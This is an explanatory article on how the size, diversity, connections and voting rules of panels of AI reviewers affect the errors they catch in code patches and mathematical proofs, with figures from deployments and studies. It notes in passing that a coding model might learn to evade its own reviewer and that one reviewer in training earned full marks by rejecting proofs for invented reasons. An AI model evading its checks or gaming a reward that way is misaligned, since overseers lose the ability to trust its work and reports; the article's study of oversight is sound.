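# How the size, connections and diversity of a panel of AI reviewers affect the errors it catches

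## What is a panel of AI reviewers, and what can be varied in it?

A panel of AI reviewers is several AI models, or several runs of one model, that check the same work for errors. Their separate judgements inform a single decision. The work could be a proof or a research report, but the clearest examples come from software, where programmers reviewed each other's changes long before AI reviewers existed.

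Suppose someone reports a bug in Django, a framework for building websites in the programming language Python. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code, writes a patch, which is a set of changes meant to fix the bug. It submits the patch as a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to shared code, and the automated tests pass. A second model, the reviewer, then receives the bug report, the code and the patch, and must accept or reject the patch. The reviewer is still useful after the tests pass because they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects judged 296 AI-written pull requests and would have rejected many that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

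People used to do this reading, and in many companies they can no longer keep up. Salesforce saw its code volume grow by about 30% while the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell; Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* treats this as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with those changes. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Some 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. (CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.)

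### Reviewers in use

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI. The reviewer and the agent that writes code are both part of Codex, the company's coding system, and are the same underlying model given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might learn to evade its own checks, and they look for signs of this indirectly. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote alone. 46% of those comments lead to a code change, against 53% of comments on human-written pull requests, and Trębacz and colleagues conclude that oversight has not meaningfully weakened. But these figures cover only defects the reviewer commented on, so they leave out any defect that the coding agent and the reviewer both overlook because they are the same model.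 In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a consistently larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in Codex's code.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a panel on nearly all of its own pull requests. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Several agents search each change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks the suspected bugs against the code's actual behaviour to filter out false positives. According to *Code Review*, the documentation for the customer version, the remaining findings neither approve nor block the change, so a person still decides whether to accept it.

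Assembled, which makes customer-support software, lets its panel approve code changes as well as review them. It adopted this system after the median wait for a first human review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 in five months. In the system, which Wang describes in *Code review bottlenecks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 review each pull request independently, and an orchestrator, another run of GPT-5.6, reads both reviews and decides whether to approve. The orchestrator follows a written policy that, for instance, bars automatic approval of changes of 1,000 lines or more. Within three weeks of the full launch, the system was approving 43% of all merged changes. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed at 0.8%, though Wang cautions that the period is too short to settle the effect on bugs. Since September 2026, administrators on GitHub, the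 largest host of shared code, have also been able to let its Copilot reviewer approve pull requests, though the option is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer that either accepts or flags each output can make two kinds of error: a miss, when it accepts a faulty output, and a false alarm, when it flags a sound one. The catch rate, or recall, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags.

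A catch rate alone doesn't measure skill. A program that rejects every patch unread has a catch rate of 100%, and one that rejects 60% of patches at random has a catch rate of about 60%. Skill is measured by the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which is zero for both programs. A low rate of incorrect findings doesn't show skill by itself either. Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its panel's findings as incorrect, but a panel could reach that figure by commenting only on the most obvious bugs.

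Developers choose where to sit between the two mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues want a reviewer's comments to maximise the following quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

They knowingly missed some errors to keep false alarms down, reasoning that programmers bypass a noisy reviewer. They make the opposite choice for the automatic checks used in training a code-writing model, where they tolerate over-sensitivity. Instructions alone can shift a reviewer's balance between catching more errors and raising fewer false alarms. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz (2025) explained that GPT-5 lists a great many issues, including many spurious ones, when told to report everything, and becomes more precise but less thorough when told to report only serious bugs. Trębacz also recalled dismissing one of the reviewer's comments as wrong, then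 discovering after an hour of digging that it was right. Deciding what counts as a false alarm takes judgement, which affects every measurement of reviewers.

### How well one reviewer does

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured single reviewers on faults that ordinary tests do not reveal. They took 90 Django patches that AI agents had written and that had all passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. A stricter set of tests, followed by a check of every label against written rules, divided them into 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, the largest, then Sonnet and Haiku) each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and write and run tests of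 their own, but had no internet access. Opus at high effort produced these verdicts:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 55 wrong patches | 30 (catches) | 25 (misses) |
| 35 correct patches | 2 (false alarms) | 33 |

Its catch rate was 55% and its false-alarm rate 6%. This was the best result of the nine settings:

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 misses, 2 false alarms | 26 misses, 2 false alarms | 25 misses, 2 false alarms |
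| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 misses, 2 false alarms | 33 misses, 3 false alarms | 27 misses, 3 false alarms |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 misses, 2 false alarms | 35 misses, 7 false alarms | 28 misses, 4 false alarms |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Haiku's results show why both columns of mistakes matter. Going from low to medium effort raised its catch rate from 22% to 36%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 6% to 20%, so the gap between the two hardly changed. Haiku rejected more patches but became almost no better at telling wrong patches from correct ones.

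The usefulness of such a reviewer depends on the share of patches that are faulty. About 16.7% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. Out of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be faulty, and Opus at high effort would catch about 91 of them, miss 76 and wrongly flag about 48 sound patches. Sound patches would make up 91.2% of those it accepts, compared with 83.3% with no reviewer.

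In many of the misses, the reviewer noticed the defect but accepted the patch anyway. Across all settings, the reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their written feedback named the defect that the stricter tests had exposed.

The reviewer may sometimes have been right to accept a patch that failed the stricter tests, because those tests derive from the official fix and can demand behaviour that the bug report never mentions. Shen and colleagues had a model judge, for each of the 55 wrong patches, whether the report required what the failing test checks. The model's answer was no for 32 patches, yes for 6, and unclear for most of the rest. These judgments are weak evidence, because the model was Claude Opus 5.5, one of the reviewers under test. Excluding the 32 doubtful patches lowers the miss rate, but Opus at high effort still accepted 8 of the remaining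 23, or 35%.

Shen and colleagues have since widened the study to 1,800 reviews by 12 models from six families, in 20 settings, and retitled it *More Effort or a Different Model?*. They now count 51 patches as wrong and 39 as correct, though 26 of the 51 "wrong" labels are in doubt. On these labels, Opus 5.5 at high effort accepts 41% of the wrong patches, which is below the earlier floor of 45%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon accepts only 10%, but it also rejects 33% of the correct ones. At those rates, Gemini would produce about 16 misses and 278 false alarms on the same 1,000 patches, and nearly two thirds of its rejections would be of correct patches. Whether it is the better reviewer depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

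The production reviewer at the delivery company DoorDash uses one Claude model to scout a change and another to review it. On a set of 105 cases, its catch rate, weighted by severity, was 53.6%, similar to that of Opus. A single GPT 5.5 reviewer without a scout reached 30.7%.

### Number, connections, diversity and the rule

The number of reviewers is the simplest thing to vary, but an extra reviewer helps only if it catches errors the others missed. When Shen and colleagues ran Opus at high effort a second time on 20 of their patches, it repeated its verdict on all 20. With so few repeats, the true rate of reversal could still be as high as 16%, but a panel of identical copies would probably have behaved much like one reviewer.

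This is why people are interested in diversity, meaning how much the reviewers differ. They may be different models, as at Assembled, or have different instructions, as at Anthropic, where each agent looks for a different class of bug. Diversity is meant to avoid correlated errors, which are mistakes that reviewers make on the same items more often than independent reviewers would. Using different models does not guarantee this. In the study of Claude reviewers, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. They missed 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 expected if their errors were independent.

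A panel's connections are the pattern of who sees whose verdicts, reasons or test results. The two reviewers at Assembled work in separate sandboxes, and only the orchestrator reads both reviews. A designer could instead let the reviewers read each other's findings and argue, which might correct a mistake or spread it.

The effect of these choices depends on the rule that combines the reviewers' verdicts into one decision. Opus at medium effort caught 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort caught 27, including 22 that Opus also caught. If one rejection were enough to stop a patch, the pair would have caught 34. If both had to reject it, they would have caught 22, fewer than either reviewer alone. The first rule would also stop every correct patch that either reviewer wrongly rejected. A team at OpenAI uses a rule close to the first one. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026)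 describes the team's product of about a million lines, all written by Codex, where the authoring agent keeps revising each change "until all agent reviewers are satisfied" and human review is optional.

### Detecting an error and choosing an answer

Many experiments on groups of language models test answer selection rather than review. Several models each produce an answer, and a vote or a judge picks one. If three models answer an arithmetic question with 12, 12 and 15, the vote picks 12 without any model having to find the error behind the 15. False alarms can't occur either, because the vote or judge always picks an answer instead of reporting errors.

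A reviewer judges a single patch with no alternative to compare it with, and "nothing is wrong" may well be the right verdict. Voting also works differently. When a question has many possible wrong answers, models that err may disagree with each other, so two correct answers can outvote three different wrong ones. In review, however, everyone who wrongly accepts a faulty patch casts the same vote.

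Writers on AI review often apply evidence from one task to the other. Zietsman (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the author shares its blind spots, and cites, among other work, a 2025 study by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen. In that study, models trained on similar data converged on the same plausible but wrong programs, so picking the most popular candidate amplified the shared mistake. This is good evidence that models err alike, but it does not show how often a reviewer would have accepted one of those programs when asked directly whether it was faulty. Zietsman concedes that none of the cited studies measured shared failures in a plain pairing of author and reviewer.

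## How should the reviewers' verdicts be combined?

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is about groups that choose by majority vote between two alternatives, one of them correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members' errors are independent, so that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, then the majority is right more often as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For example, when each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

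A reviewer can be right most of the time and still miss most errors, which weakens this case for letting AI reviewers vote. If one output in ten is faulty, a reviewer that catches 30% of faulty outputs and flags 5% of sound ones is right 88.5% of the time, almost entirely because it accepts sound work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out a conditional version of the theorem that deals with this case. It requires each juror to do better than a coin toss both on guilty defendants and on innocent ones. For reviewers, that means flagging more than half of the faulty outputs and accepting more than half of the sound ones. The reviewer in the example meets only the second requirement. The same is true of most of the Claude reviewers that Shen and colleagues first tested, since only three of the nine settings caught more than half of the wrong patches.

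In this version, reviewers are independent if one's verdict doesn't help predict another's, either among faulty outputs or among sound ones. The calculations assume independence, although real reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### When majority voting hides errors

If each reviewer catches less than half of the faulty outputs, the theorem implies that adding reviewers lowers the majority's catch rate. A majority of three reviewers that each catch 30% will catch 21.6%. Adding two more reviewers turns a miss into a catch only if exactly one of the first three flagged the output and both new reviewers flag it too, which happens for 4.0% of faulty outputs. It turns a catch into a miss if exactly two of the first three flagged the output and both new reviewers accept it, which happens for 9.3%. The majority's catch rate therefore falls to 16.3%, little more than half that of one reviewer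 working alone, and it would be close to zero for a very large panel.

Overall accuracy still rises, from 88.5% for one reviewer to 91.5% for a majority vote of five, because the panel rarely flags a sound output. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the panel was an improvement.

### Counting flags

Under the any-flag rule, a panel misses a faulty output only if every reviewer misses it. With *n* reviewers that each have catch rate *p*, the panel's catch rate is:

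1 − (1 − p)^n

The same formula gives the panel's false-alarm rate, with the reviewers' false-alarm rate in place of *p*. A panel can also demand more than one flag. The probability that at least *k* of *n* reviewers flag an output is:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick *i* reviewers out of *n*. Setting *k* = 1 gives the any-flag rule, and setting *k* = 3 with five reviewers gives majority rule. The table applies the formulas to five of the reviewers above and 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty.

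| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sound outputs flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30.0% | 5.0% | 45 | 40% |
| At least 1 of 5 (any-flag) | 83.2% | 22.6% | 204 | 29% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 47.2% | 2.3% | 20 | 70% |
| At least 3 of 5 (majority) | 16.3% | 0.1% | 1 | 94% |

Rejecting an output when any reviewer flags it nearly triples the catch rate, but seven in ten of those rejections are wrong. Majority rule's rejections are almost always right, but it misses 84 of the 100 faulty outputs. Requiring at least two flags catches more faulty outputs than a single reviewer does and raises fewer false alarms.

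The threshold need not be half the panel. In this example, a faulty output gets 1.5 flags on average and a sound one gets 0.25, and a good threshold lies between these averages. With 25 such reviewers and a threshold of four flags, the panel would catch 97% of faulty outputs and flag 3% of sound ones. If one flag were enough, the same panel would flag 72% of sound outputs.

Reviewers that flag too much need a high threshold. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models on code that describes computer hardware and found that they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct code. Suppose five reviewers each catch 95% of faulty outputs and flag 40% of sound ones. The any-flag rule would reject 92% of the sound outputs. Requiring four flags would reduce that to 9% and still catch 98% of the faulty ones.

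Reviewers that reject a lot of code catch some bugs by accident. *RTLReviewBench* audited 1,309 correct detections and found that 94% named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B, which rejected a lot of code, explained only 41% of the buggy modules correctly. A panel that rejects code whenever any reviewer flags it counts these accidental catches too, so its catch rate can overstate how many bugs its reviewers correctly identified.

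Majority voting can also fail by rejecting good work. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) compared ways of combining automatic checkers of computer-generated layouts. In four tasks, the checkers recognised on average less than a third of the good layouts, and a simple majority was the worst or second-worst method. It was the best method on eight of the 26 tasks and second-best on nine, so it did well where most checkers had some skill.

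In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) varied how many of 14 language models had to flag a piece of feedback before the panel rejected it. The models judged whether AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs was valid, and human experts had labelled a large part of the feedback. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Majority voting caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Independent models of the same quality would have caught only a few per cent this way, so these models must often have flagged the same items. When four flags were enough to reject, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Four was the best threshold on this data, but human labels were needed to find it.

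About 9.7% of the verdicts in the study came back in an unusable form. If acceptance requires a majority of "valid" votes, every missing verdict counts against the output. This badly distorted the majority-vote results until Jain and colleagues repaired the data. The four-flag rule ignores missing verdicts, so its results hardly changed when the data were repaired.

### Any-flag panels on mathematical proofs

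The most direct test of the any-flag rule comes from mathematics. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, had a language model check each proof several times and rejected the proof if any check found a serious error. They compared three variants:

- The simple variant checks the whole proof *n* times in parallel.
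- The vertical variant splits the proof into chunks of a few lines. Each check receives the full proof but looks for errors in one chunk only.
- The progressive variant checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a round finds an error. With *n* rounds it makes at most 2^n − 1 checks.

Huang and colleagues ran their main test on 300 graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Adding more votes barely changed the results of majority voting, while the simple any-flag rule improved steadily with each added check. Their explanation is that errors are hard to find, so a model may catch one in only a few of its attempts. Majority voting can miss errors even when the average catch rate is above one half. If a model finds some flaws in nearly every run and others in one run out of ten, a majority will keep missing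 the second group.

With three rounds of progressive checking, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, rejected about 84% of flawed proofs, up from about 68%. It also accepted fewer sound proofs, 85.7% instead of 92.3%, so false alarms nearly doubled. Huang and colleagues score reviewers by the harmonic mean of these two rates, which rose from 0.780 to 0.849.

Twelve simple checks did slightly better, with a score of 0.87, but cost 7.1 cents per proof, compared with 1.4 cents for the progressive variant and 0.6 cents for a single check. Part of the saving comes from the rule that one flag settles the verdict, which makes the remaining checks unnecessary. If the five reviewers in the earlier example worked one after another and stopped at the first flag, a faulty output would need 2.8 reviews on average and a sound one 4.5.

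Huang and colleagues then read a sample of the false alarms (proofs that the benchmark's graders had marked correct but the progressive variant had rejected).

| Model | False alarms read | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

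For the three stronger models, 42 of the 50 supposed false alarms pointed to a real error that the graders had overlooked or excused. Of these errors, 27 were critical and 15 were typos or slips that an author could easily fix, and whether those 15 justify a rejection depends on the standard. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of the 20 supposed false alarms were nonsense. The benchmark figures therefore overstate the risk of the any-flag rule with strong reviewers, but are about right for weak ones. However, the samples are small, and the people who read them had designed the method.

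The rule also helped when Huang and colleagues built it into a system that writes, checks and revises proofs. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 points by itself, 17 with twelve simple checks per proof and 22 with progressive checking.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied the any-flag rule on a much larger scale. DeepSeek's model writes 64 candidate proofs of a hard problem and checks each one 64 times in parallel. It then revises the best candidates to address the reported errors, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passes all 64 checks. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

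With so many checks, each one needs a very low false-alarm rate. If each check independently flagged 5% of sound proofs, a sound proof would pass all 64 only 4% of the time. For it to pass 90% of the time, each check could flag no more than about one sound proof in 600. DeepSeek's system is partly protected against false alarms because it sends rejected proofs back for revision and keeps other candidates under consideration.

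Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, examined how the any-flag rule affects recall (the catch rate) and precision (the share of flags that are right). In their method, a language model rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model checks each module separately, and a final step, the calibrator, then decides which reported errors count. They repeat the process up to eight times and keep every error that any run reports. More runs can only add flags, so recall rises and precision tends to fall.

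How much recall the extra runs bought depended on the material:

- On 200 competition proofs, eight runs found about 90% of the faulty steps. Plain repeated review, in which a model reads the whole proof each time, did equally well but flagged more sound steps. The new method flagged 28% fewer of them per proof.
- On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs, and reported several others per paper that the authors had never mentioned. Some of those may be real.
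- On 16 research-level proofs that mathematicians had refereed, one run of the new method found 66% of the errors with a precision of 77%. Further runs raised recall only to 71%. Plain review started at 54% and hardly gained anything from repetition.

The third set has only 24 errors, but Barkallah and colleagues used a stronger model on it, GPT-5.5, and repetition helped least there. If the reviewers were independent, eight runs would raise a catch rate of 54% to above 99%.

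### Confirming each flag

A threshold filters out false alarms by requiring more than one reviewer to flag the same output, but it also discards errors that only one reviewer could find. The alternative is to let any reviewer raise a flag and have a second stage check each flag. Anthropic's code-review panel has such a stage.

Suppose that, in the five-reviewer example, the second stage confirms 90% of the any-flag panel's correct rejections and 20% of its wrong ones. The catch rate would fall from 83.2% to 75%, and the false-alarm rate from 22.6% to 4.5%. Together, the two stages would flag slightly fewer sound outputs than one reviewer alone and catch two and a half times as many faulty ones.

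This depends on whether models judge a specific accusation better than they judge a whole piece of work, and there is good evidence that they do. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how well the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b's verdicts separated valid research-level proofs from invalid ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged individual proposed errors.

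Their system, OSVerify, searches a proof for errors at several levels of detail. It then asks a validator 16 times whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to sink the proof, and rejects the proof if any single error gets enough votes. Nie and colleagues compared this with rules that combine 16 verdicts on the whole proof. They allowed each rule to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. These are the catch rates with GPT-5-mini:

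| Rule | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 0% | 82.9% | 0% |
| All 16 must flag | 34.6% | 50.9% | 32.3% |
| Best threshold | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

A zero means that the rule broke the 5% limit and therefore could not be used. The any-flag rule broke it on two of the three sets, which seems to clash with the results of Huang and colleagues. On Hard2Verify, one of the sets that Huang and colleagues also used, it matched the best threshold. Mislabelled proofs are unlikely to explain the failure on Putnam100, whose valid proofs are published official solutions. The any-flag rule does find more errors, but it often cannot stay within a strict limit on false alarms. (The thresholds in the last two rows are the best ones for these very proofs, so a real deployment would probably do somewhat worse.)

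As Nie and colleagues increased the number of verdicts on the whole proof from 1 to 64, the catch rate at a given limit levelled off below OSVerify's. They also ran OSVerify with frontier models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after they were corrected.

Two other systems support the same conclusion. When Barkallah and colleagues removed the calibrator's judgement and accepted every flag from the module checks, their method did worse than plain review. Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the errors reported in a review exist. Without it, their reviewer could earn full marks in training by rejecting a flawed proof for an invented reason.

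They also used it to label new proofs without human graders, in a procedure that combines all the rules discussed so far. Many reviewers examine a proof, and any of them may report an error. Several meta-verifiers then check each critical review, and a majority must confirm it. The proof gets a low grade only if a set number of confirmed reviews agree on that grade, and it counts as correct only if no reported error is confirmed. They send unclear cases to a person or drop them from the data. Majority voting makes more sense for confirming errors than for judging whole proofs, because a model that judges specific errors well can meet Condorcet's condition on both real and invented errors.

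### Which mistakes cost more

In the five-reviewer example, where one output in ten is faulty, switching from a two-flag threshold to the any-flag rule catches 36 more faulty outputs and wrongly flags 183 more sound ones per 1,000 outputs. This is worthwhile if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. Switching from two flags to a majority is worthwhile only if a false alarm is more than 1.6 times as harmful as a miss.

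False alarms do little harm when a machine deals with them. One OpenAI team's coding agent revises its work until every AI reviewer is satisfied, so a false alarm mainly uses extra computing time. False alarms can still do some harm, since Huang and colleagues saw their system "correct" some solutions that were already right. The any-flag rule suits work on payment systems and security checks, where a flaw can do far more damage than another round of revision.

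False alarms matter more when a person must investigate every flag, especially when errors are rare. If only 1% of outputs were faulty in the same example, the any-flag rule would beat a threshold of two only if a miss were at least 56 times as harmful as a false alarm. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports this problem in programs that look for fabricated references in scientific papers, and assumes that about 2% of references are fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lookup found no match, which amounts to an any-flag rule across databases. But real papers are often missing from one database or another. Lookups more than tripled the model's false-alarm rate, to 43%. At that rate, only about one flag in 22 would be right, and the rest would accuse innocent authors.

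Kim and colleagues got much better results by letting a rule-based program settle the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to the model. This method caught 99% of the fabricated references with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, which means about one flag in three would be right. However, they developed the program alongside the test and regard these figures as an upper bound.

In a search for new mathematical proofs, the rare thing is a valid result, and a false alarm may throw away the only one. Experts then read whatever the panel accepts. If a share *s* of the candidates is valid, the number of proofs they must read for each valid one is:

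1 + (1 − s)(1 − catch rate) / (s(1 − false-alarm rate))

If 2% of candidate proofs are valid and there is no panel, someone has to read 50 proofs on average to find a valid one. At the rates GPT-5-mini reached on Putnam100, the best voting threshold would reduce that to about 23, and OSVerify would reduce it to about 10. In this setting, it makes sense to cap false alarms first and then catch as many errors as the cap allows, as Nie and colleagues do.

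## How often do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

The formulas for the any-flag rule and the majority rule assume that reviewers err independently. Researchers test this assumption by listing the items each model gets wrong and measuring how much the lists overlap.

Their usual measure is the phi coefficient (φ), which is the ordinary correlation between two series in which 1 stands for an error and 0 for a correct answer. If one reviewer errs with probability *a*, another with probability *b*, and both err on the same item with probability *c*, then:

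φ = (c − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

φ is 0 if shared errors are as common as chance predicts, and 1 if both reviewers err on exactly the same items. It is negative if they tend to err on different ones. Two careless reviewers will share many misses by chance, and the formula subtracts those. For the two Claude reviewers that missed 21 of the same wrong patches in the study by Shen and colleagues, φ is about 0.57.

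Even a moderate correlation reduces what a second reviewer adds. Under the any-flag rule, two reviewers that each catch 30% of faulty outputs would together catch 51% if they were independent, but only 43% if φ among the faulty outputs were 0.4.

For a larger panel, researchers average φ over all pairs and convert it into an effective number of reviewers. Suppose *k* reviewers have the same error variance *v* and every pair has the same φ. The variance of their average error is v(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k, while for *n* independent reviewers it would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the Kish formula, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

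n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine reviewers with an average φ of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent reviewers. As the number of reviewers, *k*, grows, this number approaches 1/φ, which is 2.56 here. Five such reviewers are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 2.52.

The effective number describes how much the average vote varies by chance. The panel's catch rate also depends on how good the reviewers are and on the voting rule. An any-flag panel misses an error only when every reviewer misses it, and pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often that happens.

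### Nine judges worth about two

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli, a researcher at Apple, gave the same questions to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tests each used 1,000 items that had already been labelled by 100 people per item, and the most common label counted as the right answer. In two of these tests, MNLI and SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the model picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in a short story. The fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the model picks the better of two responses and the benchmark already specifies the right answer.

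| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The predictions in the last row come from a simulation in which the judges kept their own error rates but voted independently. On MNLI, the real majority vote scored 22 percentage points below the prediction and beat the best single judge by only 0.2 points. On the other three tests, the best single judge beat the majority vote.

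Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looked. All nine gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Including items where they chose different wrong labels, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

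Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, but the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, however, φ rose to 0.456, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy dropped to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors.

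Weighting the votes did not help much either. One method weighted each judge by its measured accuracy. Another, Dawid–Skene, estimated the judges' error rates from their pattern of agreement, without knowing the right answers. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. A third method accounted for the correlations and closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but it did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

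Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated judges is stronger than the results allow. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. A developer would need labelled examples to identify the best judge, but the accuracy-weighting method used such labels too.

### Shared errors or ambiguous questions?

Many of these "errors" may not be errors. People often disagree about whether one sentence implies another, and a judge counts as wrong even when a large minority of people chose its answer. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most, and 22 had no label that half the annotators chose. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

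Kohli has three replies. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. RewardBench, whose answers don't depend on a vote among annotators, gave the lowest effective number of judges of the four tests. And human annotators were roughly twice as independent as the models, with groups of ten equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people.

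Kohli simulated the human groups of ten by drawing each label at random from the labels that people gave to that item, rather than following real people from item to item. The simulated annotators label any given item independently, so their shared errors can come only from ambiguous items. The comparison therefore shows how much correlation ambiguity produces by itself, though real people with common habits might overlap more. The simulated annotators' effective numbers imply a φ of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models, so ambiguity explains some of the overlap between the models, but less than half of it.

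The larger uncertainty is whether the figures apply to reviewing. None of the four tests requires a model to find an error in a piece of work, and Kohli notes that correlations may differ in code review. Even within MNLI, φ was 0.48 for contradictions and about 0.34 for neutral pairs. For a panel of reviewers, φ could differ as much between faulty and sound outputs, and only φ on faulty outputs affects the catch rate.

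### Newer models

Kohli's judges date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models from ten companies on the same three collections, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. By the Kish formula, the 32 models were together worth 1.97 independent judges on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. Kohli's nine judges were worth more on every collection. The new figures imply an average φ between 0.43 and 0.49. This doesn't prove that newer models are more alike, because the 32 also include older models and as many as five from one company, and closely related models would raise the average.

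Li and colleagues also ran a test that looks more like review. A different panel of 32 models judged 1,000 online comments, and each model either flagged a comment as toxic or let it pass. The panel was worth 1.68 judges.

The count depends on what the panel is for. On the three language collections, the 32 models reproduced the whole spread of human opinion on an item as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people did. They matched 4.2 to 6.5 people in how varied their departures from human opinion were. A review panel has to separate faulty work from sound work, so the lowest count, which is based only on whether each judge was right, suits its purpose best.

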